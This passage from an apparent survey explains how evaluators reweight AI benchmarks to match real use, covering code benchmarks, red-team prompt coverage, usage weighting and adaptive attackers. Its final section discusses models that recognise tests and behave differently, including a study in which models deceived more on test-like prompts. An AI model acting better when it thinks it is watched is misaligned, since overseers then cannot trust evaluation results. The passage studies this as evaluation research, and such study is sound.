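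To correct this, Kocijan and colleagues required the feminine and masculine passages to have equal total weight for every number of names and every position of the right name. They used a linear programme to find the non-negative weights that satisfy these constraints and minimise the sum of $\max(w_i,w_j)$ over all pairs of passages of the same gender. Because each gender's total weight is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of $|w_i-w_j|$, which keeps the weights close to equal.

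With these weights, random picking scores 1.00. The scores of 16 real systems changed by at most 0.03, so the imbalance had little effect on them. Nine passages had weights above 4, the largest being 9.7. The weights make the two halves of the test comparable, but they do not make either half representative of real use.

*Online Adaptive Metrics for Model Evaluation on Non-representative Offline Test Data*, by Piovano, Le and colleagues, describes an Amazon method meant to match real use. It was designed for a commercial system that assigns each user request to a class. Before an update is released, the old and new models are run on both the test set and a sample of live requests. A test case's weight is the share of live requests that get the same pair of answers from the two models, divided by the share of test cases that do.

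They use both models' answers because testers often add cases on which the models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 30% of test cases but only 5% of live requests, and the new model is right 90% of the time when they agree and 50% when they disagree. Its raw accuracy is 78%, and its weighted accuracy is 88%.

In an experiment on classifying research papers by title, the old model's raw accuracy on 100 test cases was 51.0%. Weighting raised the estimate to 69.5%, close to the true 72.7%. The setup favoured the method because Piovano and colleagues drew the test cases from the simulated live data, which guaranteed that the method's premise of unchanged outcomes held. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so it would not work directly for chatbots, which rarely give the same free-text response twice.

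### Predicting scores on another coding benchmark

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, apply weighting to language models that write code. Their method, BIS, predicts a model's score on new prompts for which nobody has written tests or reference solutions:

1. Convert every prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. Train one neural network to estimate the density of the embeddings in an existing benchmark, and another to do the same for the new prompts.
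3. Weight each existing prompt by its density under the second network divided by its density under the first.
4. Lower the largest 10% of the weights to the 90th percentile, and divide all the weights by their sum.
5. Compute the model's weighted score on the existing benchmark.

BIS therefore estimates two densities separately and divides them, the approach that Huang and colleagues advised against.

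The experiments used four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two sets of programming problems. One was BigCodeBench, with 1,140 problems, and the other combined eight smaller benchmarks, with 992 problems. Shi and colleagues used each set to predict scores on the other. The main metric was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution. These are the average errors, in points on a 100-point scale:

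| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| BIS | 1.1 |
| Simpler autoencoder for the densities | 1.5 |
| Linear regression of scores on embeddings | 1.7 |
| Standard neural network predicting scores | 10.5 |
| Gaussian mixtures for the densities | 29.0 |

The errors for the share of problems solved on the first attempt, measured only for the smallest model, were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

The comparison does not include the raw score, but the linear-regression results suggest what its error was. For each model, the errors in the two directions are equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be if linear regression simply predicted the raw average of the existing benchmark. If so, using no weights would give an average error of about 1.75 points. BIS had a smaller error than this for the two middle-sized models but a larger one for the smallest and the largest.

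The error also depends on the clipping limit. At the four other limits that Shi and colleagues tried, the average error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, larger than the apparent error without weights. They chose the 90th percentile after seeing these errors, which an evaluator with no answers for the new prompts could not do. With only 100 prompts in each set, some errors exceeded 10 points, and the largest was 17.3.

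Shi and colleagues also suggest using a private benchmark to predict a model's score on a public one. An actual score far above the prediction could mean that the model's training data included the public answers. But a gap of a few points could equally come from errors in the weights used for the prediction.

They acknowledge that their two sets cover similar kinds of coding. The target was always another benchmark, so the results do not show how well BIS would predict performance on requests from working programmers.

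### Red-team prompts and ordinary queries

The gap is wider for safety benchmarks. Red-team evaluations use hostile prompts to see whether a model will produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two sets of such prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. It made the comparison once with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rarer words more weight, and once with sentence embeddings.

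| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were thus 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real queries. The benchmarks also differed from the real queries on two measures of distance between distributions, including the kernel distance that kernel mean matching minimises. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that together they cover only a narrow range of hostile prompts.

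These averages show a mismatch but do not measure coverage. The items in any collection on one subject, such as cooking, would resemble each other more than they resemble general queries. To weight the benchmark, evaluators need to know how many user queries have a close counterpart in it.

Kaur's broader conclusion does not depend on these measurements. Even if a model gives no harmful responses on a benchmark, evaluators cannot put an upper limit on its harm rate in deployment without assuming some link between the distributions of benchmark and deployment prompts. All the harm could come from prompts that are very rare in the benchmark but make up almost all of real use.

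Reweighting cannot establish this link for ordinary use as a whole, because the benchmarks contain only hostile prompts. This is the same problem as the missing snow images. If 1% of queries have counterparts in the benchmark and the model handles all of those safely, the overall harm rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

A second test set of ordinary queries would narrow this range far more than better weights. Suppose evaluators check 3,000 random ordinary queries and find no harmful responses. The 95% upper confidence limit on their rate of harmful responses is then about 0.1%. If 1% of all queries are hostile and 2% of those get harmful responses, hostile queries add 0.02 percentage points to the total rate. Ordinary queries could add up to 0.1 points, although harmful responses to hostile queries may do more damage.

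Weights are more useful among the hostile prompts. If fraud makes up a larger share of real attacks than of the benchmark, evaluators can give the fraud prompts more weight. However, LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show the right mix. Large weights also raise the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures, as they did for the pedestrian detector. With 520 prompts, giving one category a weight of 5 raises that limit from about 0.6% to 2.9%.

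Many benchmark prompts are also variations on the same templates, so, like successive frames from one drive, they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If $n$ prompts fall into groups of $m$ similar prompts, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For 520 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, this is about 274.

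Evaluators must also decide whether to count prompts or responses, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 with five responses to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic, the developer, reported that four prompts produced a harmful response but did not report how many responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

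### Weighting tasks by how often people use them

An average over benchmark questions can be a poor guide to what users experience, even without safety concerns. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and longer spans between them are riskier. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But people spend 80% of their walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. If the pylons were placed at random, the experienced average would be twice the ordinary average.

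If users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge, a benchmark with one question per span should give the short spans a weight of 0.4 and the long ones a weight of 1.6. If people mostly ask about well-covered subjects instead, an unweighted benchmark could underestimate how well a model performs in use.

An evaluator with usage records can replace this assumption with measured shares. The table gives an invented example for a chatbot.

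| Task | Questions | Error rate | Share of conversations | Share of users' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 400 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Coding | 400 | 20% | 15% | 55% |
| Writing | 100 | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| Factual questions | 100 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | | 21.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Both weighted figures are correct. The first is the error rate in a typical conversation, and the second is the rate in a typical hour of use. Both depend on the assumption that the benchmark questions in each category are as hard as users' own requests, which is doubtful for exam questions.

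Ni, Xue and colleagues automated the matching in *MixEval*. They extracted two million queries from web pages and used embeddings to match queries to the most similar questions in existing benchmarks. Questions that resemble many web queries are therefore the most likely to enter the new benchmark. As with the crash records that Wu and colleagues weighted, every query has a nearest match, even when the match is not very similar.

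The resulting model rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' responses. This supports using the benchmark to rank models, but it does not show that a model scoring 80% answers 80% of users' queries correctly. Ni and colleagues also found that queries from Chatbot Arena, including those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, are more technical than web queries. The right weights therefore depend on which users the evaluator wants to represent.

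### Weights that reproduce a ranking

Weights can also make a benchmark rank models as people would, without matching its prompts to real use. Gutierrez, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, developed such a method, BenchAlign. It starts from each model's right and wrong answers to thousands of benchmark questions, together with a preferred ranking of the models. If $x_i$ lists model $i$'s results and $w$ the question weights, the model's score is $s_i = w^\top x_i$. Apart from a scale factor, the method minimises

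$$\sum_{i\text{ preferred to }j}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

This penalty is large when a preferred model scores lower than its rival. The formula contains no distribution of prompts, so a question that nobody would ask can get a large weight if it helps predict the ranking. Weights can also be negative, in which case a right answer lowers the score.

After learning from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, BenchAlign ordered 64% to 77% of pairs of larger models correctly, depending on the preference. Two methods that select a smaller set of informative questions ordered 49% to 62% correctly. The preferences came from other models that imitate human or AI ratings of helpfulness and honesty, so Gutierrez and colleagues have not yet shown that the weights predict the choices of real users.

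Reweighting can rank models correctly and still give the wrong error rates. Suppose model A solves 90% of maths questions and 60% of coding questions, while model B solves 80% and 50%. Any non-negative weights rank A first, but A's estimated error rate can be anywhere from 10% to 40%, depending on the weights.

### When users and attackers adapt

The methods above assume that the mix of prompts is fixed, but a new model can change what people ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones right, and 20% of requests are hard. Its success rate is 80%. A new version gets 95% and 60% right, so a test weighted to match the old requests predicts 88%. If users then trust it with more difficult work, and half of their requests are hard, the actual rate is 77.5%, which is lower than the old version's rate even though the new version is better at both kinds of request.

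Users can also learn to avoid a model's weaknesses. In Gans's model, people who can see the pylons cross only the short spans. The same weights are suitable for comparing two versions on the same work, but predicting success after release requires a forecast of how requests will change. Piovano and colleagues' live sample has this limitation too, because it comes from people using the old model.

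Attackers deliberately change their prompts. Suppose a harmful request can take ten forms and the model refuses nine of them. Weighting the forms equally gives a failure rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries each form will succeed and can then keep using the one that works. If the developer fixes the model's failure on that form, the attacker will look for another. The operational distribution therefore depends on the model's failures, and last month's attacks may have little in common with next month's.

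For attacks, the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts is a more useful measure than an average over prompts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. Evaluators can estimate this chance by asking skilled testers to attack the model repeatedly. Kaur warns that a hundred prompts from one tester count as one trial if each prompt is based on the previous response.

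Such trials can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5. Both calculations work without weights on prompts but assume that future attackers are no more capable than the testers.

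### Models that recognise a test

A model may respond differently to the same prompt if it recognises that it is being tested. For example, it may notice that a company's name is invented or that a tool returns unrealistic data. Even if the weights match the prompts perfectly, the weighted score then has a bias of

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\big(E[\ell\mid x,\text{test}]-E[\ell\mid x,\text{use}]\big).$$

The formula contains neither the test distribution nor the weights. If, for every harmful request, a model complies 1% of the time in tests and 4% in use, every set of weights gives an estimate of 1%. The sensitivity bounds described earlier can allow for this possibility, but the test data don't determine $\Lambda$.

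In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond when prompts look less like a test. They started with 371 role-playing prompts that give a model an opportunity to deceive. For each prompt, another model wrote seven versions that sounded more natural. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to choose the version that looked most like real use. Across six models, the rewritten prompts reduced deceptive responses by 25 percentage points on average, while honest responses and refusals each rose by 13 points.

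These models therefore behaved better when the prompts looked more natural, so a test can overstate a problem as well as understate it. But the models may have responded differently because the rewriting also changed the task. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while the new version comes from a user asking for advice on how to spread them. Only 26% of the rewritten prompts passed the probe's threshold for looking like real use, compared with 15% of the originals.

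If evaluators could tell which test prompts a model had failed to recognise as tests, they could give weight only to those prompts, provided that they covered real use. The probe is not accurate enough for this, since it correctly ranks a pair of prompts, one from a test and one from real use, about 82% of the time. It also does not show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

Adding more test prompts does not solve the problem either. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, the evidence from the test is limited no matter how many prompts it contains. Replaying prompts from real conversations removes clues in the wording, but not those in the surrounding system. By scoring a random sample of real conversations, evaluators can discover that the test is misleading, but not whether the model recognised the test or the real prompts were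 harder.
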